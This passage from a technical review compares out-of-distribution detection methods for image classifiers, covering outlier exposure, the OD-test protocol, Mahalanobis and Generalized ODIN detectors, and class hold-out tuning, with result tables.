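| DOE | Yes | 20.4, 15.6 | 37.8, 45.4 | 54.1, 37.6 |
| DAL | Yes | 20.9, 21.4 | 35.3, 47.3 | 51.9, 35.8 |
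| AOE | Yes | 17.4, 10.6 | 30.1, 46.1 | 50.8, 33.1 |

AOE beats plain outlier exposure in every column, by 0.6 to 8.7 points. Its gain over T2FNorm, which trains without outliers, depends heavily on the dataset. On the 200 ImageNet classes, AOE is about five points better on near outliers and eight points worse on far ones, so T2FNorm has the lower average. Plain outlier exposure barely improves on the softmax baseline for far outliers there, although its auxiliary set is the other 800 ImageNet classes.

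Plain outlier exposure improves most over the better of the two methods that use no outliers on CIFAR-100's near outliers, where it cuts FPR95 from 54.8% to 30.7%. These near outliers are CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet images. The auxiliary set is 597 other classes from Tiny ImageNet, so it shares a source with the Tiny ImageNet test images, although the classes do not overlap. In 2018, exposure to web images hardly improved detection of CIFAR-10 by a CIFAR-100 classifier. If exposure still helps little on CIFAR-10, most of the gain comes from the Tiny ImageNet half of the test, which would fit Wang and colleagues' explanation.

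Making the outliers more varied did not reliably help. DOE and DAL beat plain exposure on CIFAR-100's far outliers but did worse than it on CIFAR-10, and MixOE was worse than the softmax baseline in most columns. DOE also lowered classification accuracy on the 200 ImageNet classes from 86.4% to 79.9%.

Wan and colleagues also tried giving each outlier a random class label. On CIFAR-10, FPR95 was 20.5% for near outliers and 15.5% for far ones, close to the 19.8% and 13.1% for uniform labels, as Meinke and Hein's argument about random labels would predict. With T fixed at 4.5, FPR95 was 18.7% for near outliers and 11.4% for far ones. Most of AOE's advantage on CIFAR-10 therefore comes from using labels that are less soft than uniform ones, and learning the temperature lowers FPR95 by about one more percentage point.

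## The three-dataset test: tuning on one kind of outlier, testing on another

Many of the best results so far come from detectors tested on the same kind of outlier they were tuned on. This is true of the main ODIN experiments and of the experiment in which a CIFAR-10 classifier trained on house numbers rejected nearly all other house numbers. *Does Your Model Know the Digit 6 Is Not a Cat?* (Shafaei, Schmidt and Little, 2018) proposed OD-test, a procedure that always tests a detector on a different dataset from the one used to tune it.

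### What a two-dataset test rewards

The usual protocol uses one inlier dataset and one outlier dataset. The developer splits each in half, tunes the detector on the first halves and tests it on the second halves. The split stops a detector from doing well by memorising individual images, but the detector can still learn some feature that separates only these two datasets.

Suppose the inliers are CIFAR-10 photographs and the outliers are MNIST digits, which are greyscale. A rule that rejects every greyscale image would be nearly perfect on the held-out halves of these datasets. But on an equal mix of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 photographs, it would accept almost everything and be about 50% accurate, the same as guessing.

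The two-dataset figure is still the right one for a developer who expects only the known kind of outlier, as in a factory with one recurring fault. It is misleading as a prediction of how the detector will handle other kinds.

### The procedure

OD-test gives three datasets separate roles. The source dataset supplies the inliers, a second dataset supplies the tuning outliers and a third supplies the test outliers. With CIFAR-10 as the source, MNIST for tuning and CIFAR-100 for testing, the softmax baseline goes through these steps:

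1. Train a classifier on 40,000 CIFAR-10 images. This leaves one setting open, the threshold on the top probability.
2. Choose the threshold that best separates 10,000 other CIFAR-10 images from an equal number of MNIST digits.
3. Keep that threshold and measure accuracy on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images mixed with an equal number of CIFAR-100 images.
4. Repeat step 3 with every other compatible dataset as the test set, then repeat steps 2 and 3 with every other dataset as the tuning set, and average the accuracies.

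What happens in step 2 varies a lot between methods. The table covers most of those that Shafaei and colleagues compared.

| Method | Trained on the source | Fitted to the tuning outliers |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax baseline | Classifier | Threshold |
| ODIN | Classifier | Temperature, ε and threshold |
| ScoreSVM | Classifier | Linear rule on the class outputs |
| MC-Dropout | Classifier | Threshold on the entropy of seven averaged predictions |
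| Deep ensemble | Five classifiers | Threshold on the entropy of their averaged predictions |
| Nearest neighbours | Nothing (it stores the images) | Linear rule on the distances to the nearest images |
| Autoencoder | Autoencoder | Centre and threshold for the reconstruction error |
| PixelCNN++ | Density model | Threshold |
| Binary classifier | Nothing | Every weight of a network |

Every method in the comparison used tuning outliers, at least to set a threshold. OD-test has a version that skips step 2 for unsupervised detectors, but Shafaei and colleagues did not run it.

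### The experiments

The study used seven image datasets and two kinds of random noise. MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and NotMNIST (letters in various fonts) have the smallest images, with 784 pixels each. STL-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, has the largest, with 27,648 colour values each. CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet fall in between. Each dataset except NotMNIST was used in turn as the source, while NotMNIST and the noise were used only as outliers.

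The published version, *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, compares results on 46 pairs of datasets with results on 308 triples. Six sources with eight outlier sets each would give 48 pairs and 336 triples. The lower counts fit a design in which CIFAR-10 and STL-10 never serve as outliers for each other, probably because they share nine of their ten classes. Where datasets overlapped less, Shafaei and colleagues removed only the shared classes.

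Shafaei and colleagues measured accuracy on equal numbers of inliers and outliers, so a random guess scores 50%. They complained that earlier papers, which reported several metrics on many pairs of datasets, often claimed the best result on one metric in a limited setting.

### How the methods did

The binary classifier was almost perfect when its tuning and test outliers came from the same dataset. When the test outliers came from a third dataset, its average accuracy was 68% with both VGG-16 and ResNet-50, two standard image networks. If it still accepted nearly all the inliers, it caught only about 36% of the new outliers. A developer who compared methods on pairs of datasets could easily have picked it as the best.

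ODIN did best on the larger images, but its average accuracy was below 80%, and accuracies on those images were generally between 60% and 78%. Some methods that need little computation did well. On average, a rule based on the raw-pixel distance to the nearest training image beat both the softmax baseline and the ensemble of five networks. Measuring the distance on features learned by an autoencoder gave worse results, and the number of neighbours made little difference.

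Nearest neighbours worked about as well as any other method on the small greyscale images, but its accuracy fell towards 50% on larger ones. Image size does not fully explain the drop, because the method did better on STL-10 than on TinyImageNet, whose images have fewer than half as many values. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain the same number of images, all the same size, yet every method except nearest neighbours was much less accurate when CIFAR-100 was the source. Shafaei and colleagues concluded that the number of classes, a rough measure of how varied the inliers are, mattered more than the number of pixels.

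The autoencoder was nearly perfect with MNIST as the source and much worse on complex photographs. It rejects an image whose reconstruction error is far from the usual value in either direction, because some outliers are easier to reconstruct than inliers. PixelCNN++, which rejects only images of low density, did worse than guessing in some settings. This fits its tendency to give house numbers a higher density than the photographs it was trained on.

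The softmax baseline, ScoreSVM and ODIN all did better on average with VGG-16 than with ResNet-50, although ResNet-50 was the better image classifier.

### What the average accuracy hides

A drop in accuracy on a third dataset does not always mean that the detector learned the wrong features. In the one-dimensional example, inliers follow N(0,1) and outliers may follow N(4,1) or N(2,1). The best cut-off for an equal mix is 2 for the farther outliers and 1 for the nearer ones. The accuracies, in per cent, are:

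| Tuning outliers | Cut-off | Tested on N(4,1) | Tested on N(2,1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| N(4,1) | 2 | 97.7 | 73.9 |
| N(2,1) | 1 | 92.0 | 84.1 |

Average accuracy is 91% when tuning and test outliers match and 83% when they differ. But both detectors rank inputs in the same order, and that order is the best possible for either kind of outlier, so AUROC would not drop. Lower accuracy in OD-test can therefore come from a score that ranks new outliers badly, a misplaced threshold, or both. A developer can avoid the misplaced threshold by setting it on inliers alone.

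The average also counts every outlier dataset equally. If CIFAR-10 is the source and STL-10 is left out, five of the seven outlier sets are digits, clothing, letters or noise, and only two are photographs. A detector that was perfect on those five and guessed on the photographs would average 86%. That average would be a poor guide to performance in an application where most outliers are photographs of unfamiliar objects.

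Some triples are also easier than they appear, because the tuning and test outliers are similar. With MNIST as the source, for example, a detector can be tuned on CIFAR-10 and tested on CIFAR-100, whose images look much alike. Shafaei and colleagues recognised that similar tuning and test sets can reward overfitting, and averaged over many combinations to reduce the effect.

The equal mix of inliers and outliers is unrealistic for most uses, where outliers are rare and false alarms can far outnumber them. Shafaei and colleagues chose it to measure how well methods separate the two groups without knowing how common outliers are, and left other choices to practitioners.

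### Tuning on several kinds of outlier

OD-test tunes on one outlier dataset at a time, but a developer can usually collect a few. *A Benchmark of Medical Out of Distribution Detection* (Cao, Huang and colleagues, 2020) reused some of the OD-test code on chest X-rays, retinal photographs and tissue slides, and found nearly the opposite ranking of methods. The best method on average was a binary classifier.

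For images unrelated to the medical task, such as digits given to a chest X-ray model, they drew three groups of outliers for tuning and tested on the rest. They suspect this extra variety explains the binary classifier's success. The differences between the top four methods shrank quickly as they increased the number of tuning groups.

Two other differences probably helped. Their binary classifier used the internal features of a network already trained on the medical task, while the one in OD-test learned directly from the images. Their tuning and test outliers also did not always come from separate collections. In the chest X-ray experiments, five of the 14 groups were X-rays of different body parts from a single collection, so about 77% of random draws would put at least one of them in the tuning set and others in the test set.

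No method did significantly better than guessing on near outliers, which were chest X-rays showing diseases absent from the training data.

### The gap with modern networks

The networks in OD-test date from before 2018, so its gaps may differ in size on current networks. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, ran a similar test on 11 public ImageNet networks and six CIFAR-100 architectures. They fitted each detector twice, once on other images from the test outlier dataset and once on images from all the remaining outlier datasets, and tested both fits on the same images. They used AUROC, so a misplaced threshold cannot cause the gap between the two fits.

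The reference score uses no outliers. It measures the Mahalanobis distance from an image's features to the mean of each class, then takes the log of the smallest distance minus the log of the variance of the distances. The other detectors use outliers to set their parameters, which range from a single constant to the weights of a small neural network. The table gives AUROC in per cent.

| What the outliers determine | ImageNet: same dataset, held out | CIFAR-100: same dataset, held out |
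|---|---|---|
| Nothing (reference score) | 89.1, 89.1 | 80.8, 80.8 |
| One constant | 89.9, 89.4 | 82.3, 80.8 |
| Linear weights on 13 summaries of the class distances | 92.1, 90.2 | 85.2, 80.4 |
| Small neural network on the same 13 summaries | 93.4, 89.8 | 87.6, 79.8 |
| Linear weights on all the features | 98.9, 91.7 | 94.5, 74.7 |

The method in the last row is the closest to a plain binary classifier. On CIFAR-100, it scores almost 14 points above the reference score under the usual protocol, but six points below using no outliers when the test dataset is held out. On ImageNet, the known outliers still helped when the test dataset was held out, but the gain was 2.5 points, compared with 9.8 under the usual protocol.

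The gap shrank as Lee and Kang added more outlier datasets to the fit, and it was still shrinking when they added the last one. This supports Cao and colleagues' explanation that more varied tuning outliers make a binary classifier more reliable.

Tuning a single constant on the dataset that the OpenOOD benchmark sets aside for tuning produced no gap on either benchmark. Lee and Kang conclude that this common practice is sound for one constant but fails for anything more flexible. That conclusion may be too general, because they tested only one such constant. ODIN has just two settings, yet in its own transfer test the wrong tuning set eliminated most of its improvement on one dataset.

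### Why the gap arises

The number of parameters is only part of the explanation. Lee and Kang fitted the same kind of linear detector to an image's distances from all the classes, once with the distances in class order and once sorted by size. Both versions contain the same numbers, but only the class-order version shows which class the image is close to. The class-order version had a gap of 8.3 points on ImageNet and 16.8 on CIFAR-100, compared with 3.1 and 6.8 for the sorted version.

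If the outliers used for tuning are satellite photographs, many of them may lie close to the class "quilt". A detector given the class labels can then learn to reject anything near "quilt", which works for other satellite photographs but not for X-rays. A detector given only the sorted distances has to rely on something more general, such as the distance to the nearest class.

For a linear detector, Lee and Kang derive the size of the gap. Suppose the inliers and each set of outliers have the same spread and differ only in their averages. Let Δ be the vector from the inlier average to the average of the test outliers, with lengths adjusted for the spread. A detector fitted to the test outliers scores inputs along Δ and separates the two groups by its full length, ‖Δ‖. A detector fitted to other outliers scores inputs along a different direction, at an angle θ to Δ, and separates them by only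 ‖Δ‖cos θ. The gap is therefore

‖Δ‖ · (1 − cos θ)

If the length is 3, increasing the angle from 0 to 60 degrees reduces the separation from 3 to 1.5 and AUROC from 98% to 86%. At 90 degrees the separation is zero and AUROC is 50%, no better than chance. The angle was 180 degrees in the earlier example, with tuning outliers at 4 and test outliers at −4, so AUROC was close to zero.

The formula agreed well with experiments, with a rank correlation of 0.97 between predicted and measured gaps on the ImageNet networks. A developer with several outlier datasets can compute it for each one without refitting the detector. It cannot predict the gap for kinds of outlier the developer does not have.

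### Current practice

Image benchmarks now commonly use different outliers for tuning and testing, though the separation can be weaker than in OD-test. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) describes tuning on outliers that share no classes with the test outliers, and says that earlier studies sometimes tuned on test samples. Outliers from different classes can still come from the same collection of photographs, with the same resolution and cropping. *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024), a survey, recommends using different outliers for tuning and testing because outliers in a clinic are hard to anticipate.

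Testing on a different kind of outlier matters just as much for methods that train the whole classifier on outliers. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025), a CIFAR-10 classifier trained with outlier exposure to TinyImageNet photographs was no better at detecting MNIST digits than one trained without outliers. It also lost more than ten points of accuracy on unusual versions of images it should have recognised.

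A similar gap appears in a related problem, detecting malicious prompts to language models. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained classifiers on the internal activations of four models, using 18 datasets of malicious and harmless prompts. For one model, AUROC was 99.6% when training and test prompts came from the same datasets, and 91.2% when Fomin tested on each dataset in turn after training on the others. Across the four models, the gap ranged from 8 to 16.5 points.

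## Tuning without outliers: Generalized ODIN and held-out classes

A developer who fears that known outliers will mislead a detector can set its hyperparameters without them. The loss in performance is easiest to see when the same detector is set up both with and without known outliers. Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized ODIN*, adapted two detectors that normally need outliers for tuning, ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector, to work without them, and proposed a new classifier design that needs none. Mondal and colleagues kept the tuning step but replaced the outliers with classes held out of the classifier's training data.

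### The Mahalanobis detector

ODIN scores a classifier's outputs, while the Mahalanobis detector scores its features, the numbers inside the network from which the outputs are computed. Lee, Lee and colleagues, who also proposed the confidence loss, introduced the detector in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018).

Write f(x) for the features of an input x. From the training images, the detector computes the mean feature vector μ_c of each class c and one covariance matrix Σ, which records how the features vary around their class means. The score is

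M(x) = max_c [−(f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)]

This score is minus the squared distance to the nearest class mean, with each direction rescaled by how much the features normally vary along it. Suppose two independent features have variances of 4 and 0.25, and the two class means are (0, 0) and (10, 0). An input at (4, 0) has a rescaled squared distance of 16/4 = 4 from the nearer mean. An input at (0, 2) is half as far from that mean before rescaling, but its rescaled squared distance is 4/0.25 = 16. It gets the lower score because inliers vary little in that direction.

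None of this needs outliers, but Lee and colleagues then added two refinements that do. The first changes the image slightly, as in ODIN, to raise M(x), and the size ε of the change has to be chosen. The second computes a score M_ℓ at each of several layers ℓ and takes the weighted sum Σ α_ℓ M_ℓ. A logistic regression trained to tell labelled inliers from labelled outliers sets the weights α_ℓ. Both refinements used a validation set of 1,000 inliers and 1,000 outliers, with the outliers drawn from the same dataset as the test outliers.

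The table shows how much each refinement contributed for a 34-layer ResNet, with CIFAR-10 as the inliers and SVHN house numbers as the outliers.

| Detector | FPR95 |
|---|---|
| Softmax baseline | 67.5 |
| ODIN, tuned on outliers | 13.5 |
| Mahalanobis, last layer only | 45.5 |
| with the image change | 7.7 |
| with several layers | 8.6 |
| with both | 3.6 |

The plain distance, which has nothing to tune, beat the softmax baseline but did clearly worse than tuned ODIN. The detector's lead over ODIN therefore came from the parts that depend on outliers.

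### Adversarial images as a substitute

Because a developer may have no outliers, Lee and colleagues also tuned both detectors on adversarial images, which they made by shifting every pixel of an inlier slightly in the direction that misleads the classifier. The next table gives FPR95 for both detectors, tuned each way on the same CIFAR-100 classifiers.

| Network | Outliers | Softmax baseline | ODIN: real outliers, adversarial images | Mahalanobis: real outliers, adversarial images |
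|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | SVHN | 73.3 | 29.4, 60.2 | 17.5, 37.8 |
| DenseNet | TinyImageNet | 82.4 | 57.4, 56.8 | 13.4, 12.8 |
| DenseNet | LSUN | 83.3 | 58.8, 57.9 | 8.6, 8.6 |
| ResNet | SVHN | 79.7 | 37.3, 87.8 | 8.1, 58.1 |
| ResNet | TinyImageNet | 79.6 | 50.8, 66.5 | 9.1, 29.7 |
| ResNet | LSUN | 81.2 | 54.4, 68.4 | 9.1, 43.4 |

Lee and colleagues wrote that their detector keeps its performance when tuned this way, which is true for the photographs on the DenseNet. On the ResNet, FPR95 rose by 20 to 50 points, and ODIN did worse than the softmax baseline on house numbers. Adversarial images are CIFAR images with a faint pattern added, so the layers most useful for detecting them need not be the most useful for detecting house numbers. Even so, the Mahalanobis detector beat the baseline in every row, which makes it a reasonable choice for someone with no outliers.

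### Removing outliers from both detectors

Hsu and colleagues went further and tuned with only inliers. For ODIN they fixed the temperature at 1000, because Liang and colleagues had found no further gain from larger values. For the Mahalanobis detector they gave every layer the same weight. The only parameter left to tune was ε, which both detectors use.

They chose the ε that gives the highest total score on a set of held-out inliers:

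ε* = argmax_ε Σ S(x̂)

Here x̂ is the altered image and S is the detector's score. The search covers six values from 0.0025 to 0.08 and needs no class labels. Because the grid is coarse and may overshoot, Generalized ODIN suggests halving the selected value.

Because ODIN's change tends to raise inlier scores more than outlier scores, a change that raises inlier scores a lot should help separate the two groups. This relies on an assumption about outliers that cannot be tested using inliers alone. Suppose ε = 0.01 raises inlier scores by 5 on average and outlier scores by 1, while ε = 0.02 raises them by 6 and 5. The rule picks 0.02, although 0.01 separates the two groups better.

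### Splitting the confidence in two

Their second proposal changes the classifier. An ordinary classifier computes the probability of a class on the assumption that the input is an inlier. Writing d_in for "the input is an inlier", that probability is a quotient:

P(y | d_in, x) = P(y, d_in | x) / P(d_in | x)

For an outlier, the joint probability of the top class and being an inlier may be small, and so may the probability of being an inlier. If these are 0.09 and 0.1, the classifier outputs their ratio, 0.9, which hides the low inlier probability that would have flagged the input.

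Hsu and colleagues therefore build the quotient into the network's last layer. Each class output becomes

f_i(x) = h_i(x) / g(x)

where g(x) is a single number between 0 and 1 for the whole input, and h_i(x) measures how well the input matches class i. They tried three measures for h_i: the usual inner product, a negative squared distance and the cosine similarity between the features and a learned vector for the class. Training uses the ordinary classification loss on inliers. At test time the score is the largest h_i(x), without the division. The divisor works like a temperature that the network sets separately for each input.

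Suppose the cosine version computes similarities of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1 and a divisor of 0.1 for a familiar image. The outputs are 9, 1 and 1, and the top probability is 0.999. For an unfamiliar image, it computes similarities of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1 and a divisor of 0.04. The outputs are 10, 2.5 and 2.5, and the top probability is also 0.999. The softmax baseline cannot separate the two images, but the largest similarity can, because it is 0.9 for the familiar image and 0.4 for the unfamiliar one.

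Nothing forces the network to split its confidence this way. The hope is that training will lower g(x) on inputs for which a high h_i(x) is hard to reach, since that also reduces the loss. Hsu and colleagues say that without outliers there is no principled way to learn the two parts, and their results support this. In a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, the cosine version's h had an AUROC of about 92% to 94% on six sets of real images. The divisor g, which should behave like the probability of being an inlier, had an AUROC between 36% and 54%, roughly chance or worse. Heavy dropout during training raised g's AUROC to between 75% and 90%, so overfitting is a likely cause.

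The design also lowered accuracy slightly on CIFAR-100, from 77.0% to 75.9% for the DenseNet and from 78.5% to 75.8% for the ResNet. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 hardly changed.

### What the outliers were worth

The next table gives FPR95 for the DenseNet. The figures for the versions without outliers are averages over three networks that Hsu and colleagues trained. They copied the figures for the tuned versions from the 2018 Mahalanobis paper. TinyImageNet and LSUN are the resized versions of those datasets.

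| Inliers | Outliers | ODIN: tuned on outliers, without | Mahalanobis: tuned on outliers, without | Generalized ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 29.4, 64.7 | 17.5, 56.7 | 23.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | 57.4, 40.6 | 13.4, 18.0 | 6.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 58.8, 36.0 | 8.6, 17.4 | 6.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 13.8, 51.3 | 9.2, 9.4 | 6.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 7.6, 48.1 | 5.0, 9.1 | 4.2 |
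| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 3.8, 40.8 | 2.8, 8.3 | 2.4 |

The Mahalanobis detector's performance dropped most with CIFAR-100 as the inliers and house numbers as the outliers. It detected 82.5% of the house numbers when tuned on outliers and 43.3% when tuned without them, while ODIN fell from 70.6% to 35.3%. Generalized ODIN, which used no outliers for training or tuning, detected 77.0%.

These comparisons mix the effect of tuning with differences between networks, because the tuned and untuned detectors ran on different networks of the same design. The softmax baseline, which has nothing to tune, detected 26.7% of the house numbers on the 2018 network and 18.9% on the later ones. Untuned ODIN's results also had a standard deviation of 16 to 18 points across the three CIFAR-10 networks on TinyImageNet and LSUN. The 2018 comparison with adversarial images avoids this problem because it used one set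 of networks. It shows a similar drop for ODIN on house numbers and a smaller one for Mahalanobis.

ODIN did better without outliers on CIFAR-100 against TinyImageNet and LSUN, but removing information is unlikely to have helped. With a CIFAR-100 DenseNet, Liang and colleagues' own tuned ODIN had an FPR95 of about 44% on both sets, close to the untuned 41% and 36%. The 2018 network was therefore probably a poor one for ODIN.

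Generalized ODIN beat both tuned detectors in every row except the first, but its advantage depended on the network. Hsu and colleagues mention that the Mahalanobis detector, which was tuned on outliers, does "slightly better" on a ResNet. With CIFAR-100 as the inliers, the gap in its favour is large. Its figures on the ResNet are 8.1% on house numbers and 9.1% on TinyImageNet, against 44.9% and 23.5% for Generalized ODIN.

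Macêdo and colleagues also object that Hsu and colleagues chose ε on the same CIFAR images they later used as test inliers. This may have inflated the results, though probably only slightly, because they picked one value from six and used no labels. A developer should still keep the two sets apart.

Their own alternative, the IsoMax loss, has no setting that depends on the data. It replaces each class output with the negative distance from the features to a learned point for that class. It multiplies these distances by 10 during training but not at test time, which leaves the predicted probabilities spread out. The score is the negative entropy of those probabilities. On a CIFAR-100 DenseNet, FPR95 was 37.0% for LSUN, 50.9% for TinyImageNet and 76.6% for house numbers, against 79% to 81% for the softmax baseline on the same network design. Accuracy did not drop, and each prediction takes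 one pass through the network. Generalized ODIN detected many more outliers, but with slower predictions and slightly lower accuracy.

### Photographs of new classes

Hsu and colleagues also tested larger images from DomainNet, which covers the same 345 classes in several styles. They trained a ResNet on photographs of 173 of the classes. The test outliers differed in class, style or both. None of the detectors used outliers for training or tuning. The table gives their AUROC.

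| Test outliers | Softmax baseline | ODIN | Mahalanobis | Generalized ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs of new classes | 75.1 | 69.9 | 53.6 | 69.8 |
| Sketches of known classes | 75.5 | 80.7 | 59.5 | 84.5 |
| Sketches of new classes | 81.8 | 85.7 | 60.4 | 89.1 |
| Quick drawings of known classes | 78.8 | 96.4 | 67.4 | 96.9 |
| Quick drawings of new classes | 80.5 | 96.9 | 66.1 | 97.4 |
| Gaussian noise | 71.3 | 95.5 | 99.9 | 99.4 |

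On photographs of new classes, the plain baseline had the highest AUROC and no detector had an FPR95 below 84%. Generalized ODIN's advantage appeared when the style also changed. The Mahalanobis detector with equal weights did worse than the baseline on every set of drawings in the table.

Known outliers might have helped here. When Liang and colleagues tuned ODIN on near outliers, the best settings they found were almost identical to the softmax baseline. Fixing the temperature at 1000 rules out those settings, and a developer without near outliers cannot detect the mistake.

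Counting the sketches of known classes as outliers rewards a detector for rejecting images that the classifier may well label correctly, such as a drawing of a dog. Selective prediction is meant to avoid such rejections.

### Holding out whole classes

Photographs of new classes are exactly what Mondal and colleagues simulate. Their method needs only the classifier's labelled training data and works for any detector with settings to choose:

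1. Pick M of the training classes at random and treat them as outliers. Train a new classifier on the remaining classes.
2. Draw several balanced tuning sets, each with images from the remaining classes and from the held-out ones.
3. Repeat with other random choices of M classes, which gives N classifiers in all.
4. Find the detector settings with the best AUROC averaged over all N classifiers and all their tuning sets.
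5. Use those settings on the original classifier, the one trained on every class.

With φ for the detector's settings and S tuning sets per classifier, step 4 minimises

ℓ(φ) = (1/N) Σ_i (1/S) Σ_j L(φ; classifier i, tuning set j)

where L is minus the AUROC. Averaging matters because a single split can be odd. If a CIFAR-10 split happens to hold out trucks while keeping cars, the simulated outliers are unusually hard to detect, and holding out frogs might give quite different settings.

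The method relies on two conjectures. The first is that settings fitted to the N classifiers also suit the original network, which is more plausible when M is small. The second is that a detector that rejects held-out classes, which come from the same collection as the inliers, will also reject outliers further away. Ye and colleagues' results with labelled shirts give reason to doubt the second conjecture in general, but here the outliers are used only to set a few numbers and do not change the original network's weights.

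To choose M, Mondal and colleagues run the search for several values, draw new tuning sets and keep the value with the best result. The results for different values aren't directly comparable, because holding out more classes changes how hard the simulated outliers are to detect. On the 200 ImageNet classes, the M chosen this way had the lowest average test AUROC for three of the five detectors. The loss in AUROC was only about 0.9 points, because M made little difference.

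### Noise and adversarial images compared

Mondal and colleagues compared held-out classes with two simpler substitutes, Gaussian noise and adversarially perturbed inliers. *Can multi-label classification networks know what they don't know?* (2021) also describes tuning ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector on noise and damaged inliers, such as averages of two images and images cut into 16 shuffled patches.

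ReAct, ASH and KNN have one setting each. ReAct clips large feature values at a threshold, ASH removes a chosen percentage of the smallest values, and KNN measures the distance to the K-th nearest training image. VRA has three settings and PLF has seven. These settings determine how each method reshapes the features before the detector computes its score. The table gives AUROC averaged over six outlier datasets.

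| Detector (settings) | CIFAR-10: noise, adversarial, held-out classes | CIFAR-100: noise, adversarial, held-out classes |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct (1) | 89.3, 89.0, 89.8 | 76.8, 79.2, 80.7 |
| ASH (1) | 77.9, 81.0, 79.8 | 79.1, 79.2, 79.0 |
| KNN (1) | 92.0, 92.0, 92.0 | 81.5, 81.5, 81.6 |
| VRA (3) | 74.5, 89.0, 89.8 | 68.7, 79.1, 80.8 |
| PLF (7) | 86.0, 87.6, 89.3 | 67.6, 80.1, 80.9 |

As with real outliers, the tuning set changes the ranking. On CIFAR-100, tuning on held-out classes instead of noise moves PLF from last of the five detectors to second place, and ASH from second place to last.

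Tuning on held-out classes gave the best average for both detectors with several settings, while tuning on noise worked poorly for them. Results on ImageNet were less consistent. For VRA on a ResNet-50, noise and held-out classes each won on two of the five outlier datasets. According to the paper's text, PLF won on all five there, but its table shows three wins. ASH did best after adversarial tuning on one network and after noise tuning on another.

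A poor choice of a single setting can also make detection much worse. On the ResNet-50, changing only K moved KNN's AUROC for separating ImageNet from iNaturalist, a set of nature photographs, from 63.8% when K was tuned on noise to 86.4% with adversarial images and 86.0% with held-out classes.

### Held-out classes against OpenOOD's outliers

Tuning on real outliers is the more demanding comparison. *OpenOOD v1.5* sets aside some outliers for tuning, and their classes do not appear among the test outliers.

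| Inliers | Tuning outliers | Near test outliers | Far test outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 TinyImageNet images from 20 classes | CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, textures, scenes |
| CIFAR-100 | The same 1,000 images | CIFAR-10, TinyImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, textures, scenes |
| ImageNet, 200 or 1,000 classes | 1,763 images from OpenImage-O | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, textures, OpenImage-O |

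OpenImage-O is a set of varied web photographs, and SSB-hard and NINCO contain classes chosen to be hard to tell from ImageNet's. The protocol is stricter than earlier practice because it also keeps the inliers used for tuning out of the test set. But in every row the tuning outliers share a source with one of the test sets, an advantage that a developer whose outliers come from a new source does not have.

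The next table shows the change in AUROC, in points, when Mondal and colleagues replaced OpenOOD's tuning outliers with held-out classes. Each cell gives the change for near outliers, then for far ones. A minus sign means that tuning on the real outliers gave a higher AUROC.

| Detector (settings) | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet, 200 classes | ImageNet, 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct (1) | +0.4, +0.6 | −0.3, +0.4 | +0.6, −1.4 | +0.1, −1.0 |
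| ASH (1) | +2.7, +2.2 | +0.2, −1.3 | −0.4, −1.2 | +0.1, −0.5 |
| KNN (1) | −0.1, −0.2 | −0.3, 0.0 | 0.0, −1.7 | +0.4, −0.3 |
| VRA (3) | −1.5, −0.5 | −0.6, −0.3 | +0.1, −1.0 | −2.5, −3.0 |
| PLF (7) | −3.0, −2.0 | +0.1, −0.3 | +0.5, −3.3 | +1.3, −3.4 |

For detectors with one setting, the two ways of tuning perform almost equally, and the largest difference is a gain for class hold-out. Detectors with more settings lose up to about three points. These losses are small compared with the damage noise did to the same detectors, so class hold-out is a sensible default when there are no outliers to tune on.

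On ImageNet, tuning on held-out classes gave worse results than tuning on real outliers in all ten far-outlier comparisons, but about equal or better results in eight of the ten near-outlier comparisons. This may be because held-out ImageNet classes are themselves near outliers. It may also be because the real outliers used for tuning come from OpenImage-O, which also supplies a third of the far test sets. The averages are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

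Class hold-out requires training many extra classifiers. The CIFAR-10 experiments needed 50, one for each of ten random splits at five values of M. CIFAR-100 needed 80 and the full ImageNet 30. Mondal and colleagues call this manageable for image classifiers on ordinary workstations but computationally demanding for large language models or for networks that label every pixel. They tested only convolutional networks. The method also needs the original training data and several classes, so it does not suit a developer who has only the finished model, or a factory with a single class of normal recordings.

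### What no method can guarantee

Tuning with an inlier-based rule instead of outliers still relies on an assumption about outliers, but a less visible one. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) asked when a detector can succeed without such an assumption. Their learner is trained only on labelled inliers. Detection is learnable for a collection of inlier and outlier distribution pairs if a single learner's error approaches the best possible for every pair as its sample grows. They proved that this is often impossible.

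The extended 2024 version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, gives a test that every learnable problem must pass when the share of outliers, α, is unknown:

lowest total error = (1 − α) · lowest error on inliers + α · lowest error on outliers

The one-dimensional example from the first section does not meet this condition. Accepting everything makes no errors on inliers, and rejecting everything makes none on outliers, so the right-hand side is zero. But with N(0,1) inliers and N(4,1) outliers in equal numbers, the best rule still gets 2.3% of inputs wrong. When inliers and outliers overlap in this way, no learner can do as well as possible for every α, because the best cut-off depends on α and the learner gets the same N(0,1) sample whatever α is.

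Measuring AUROC removes α, but the problem remains. For a single score to be best in every case, the best AUROC for an even mixture of two kinds of outlier must equal the average of the best AUROCs for each kind. The best score for outliers at N(4,1) gets 99.8%, as does its mirror image for outliers at N(−4,1). For an even mixture, the best score is the distance from zero, which gets 99.5%. The difference is small, but it means no single score is best for all three cases, and a sample of inliers doesn't reveal which case applies.

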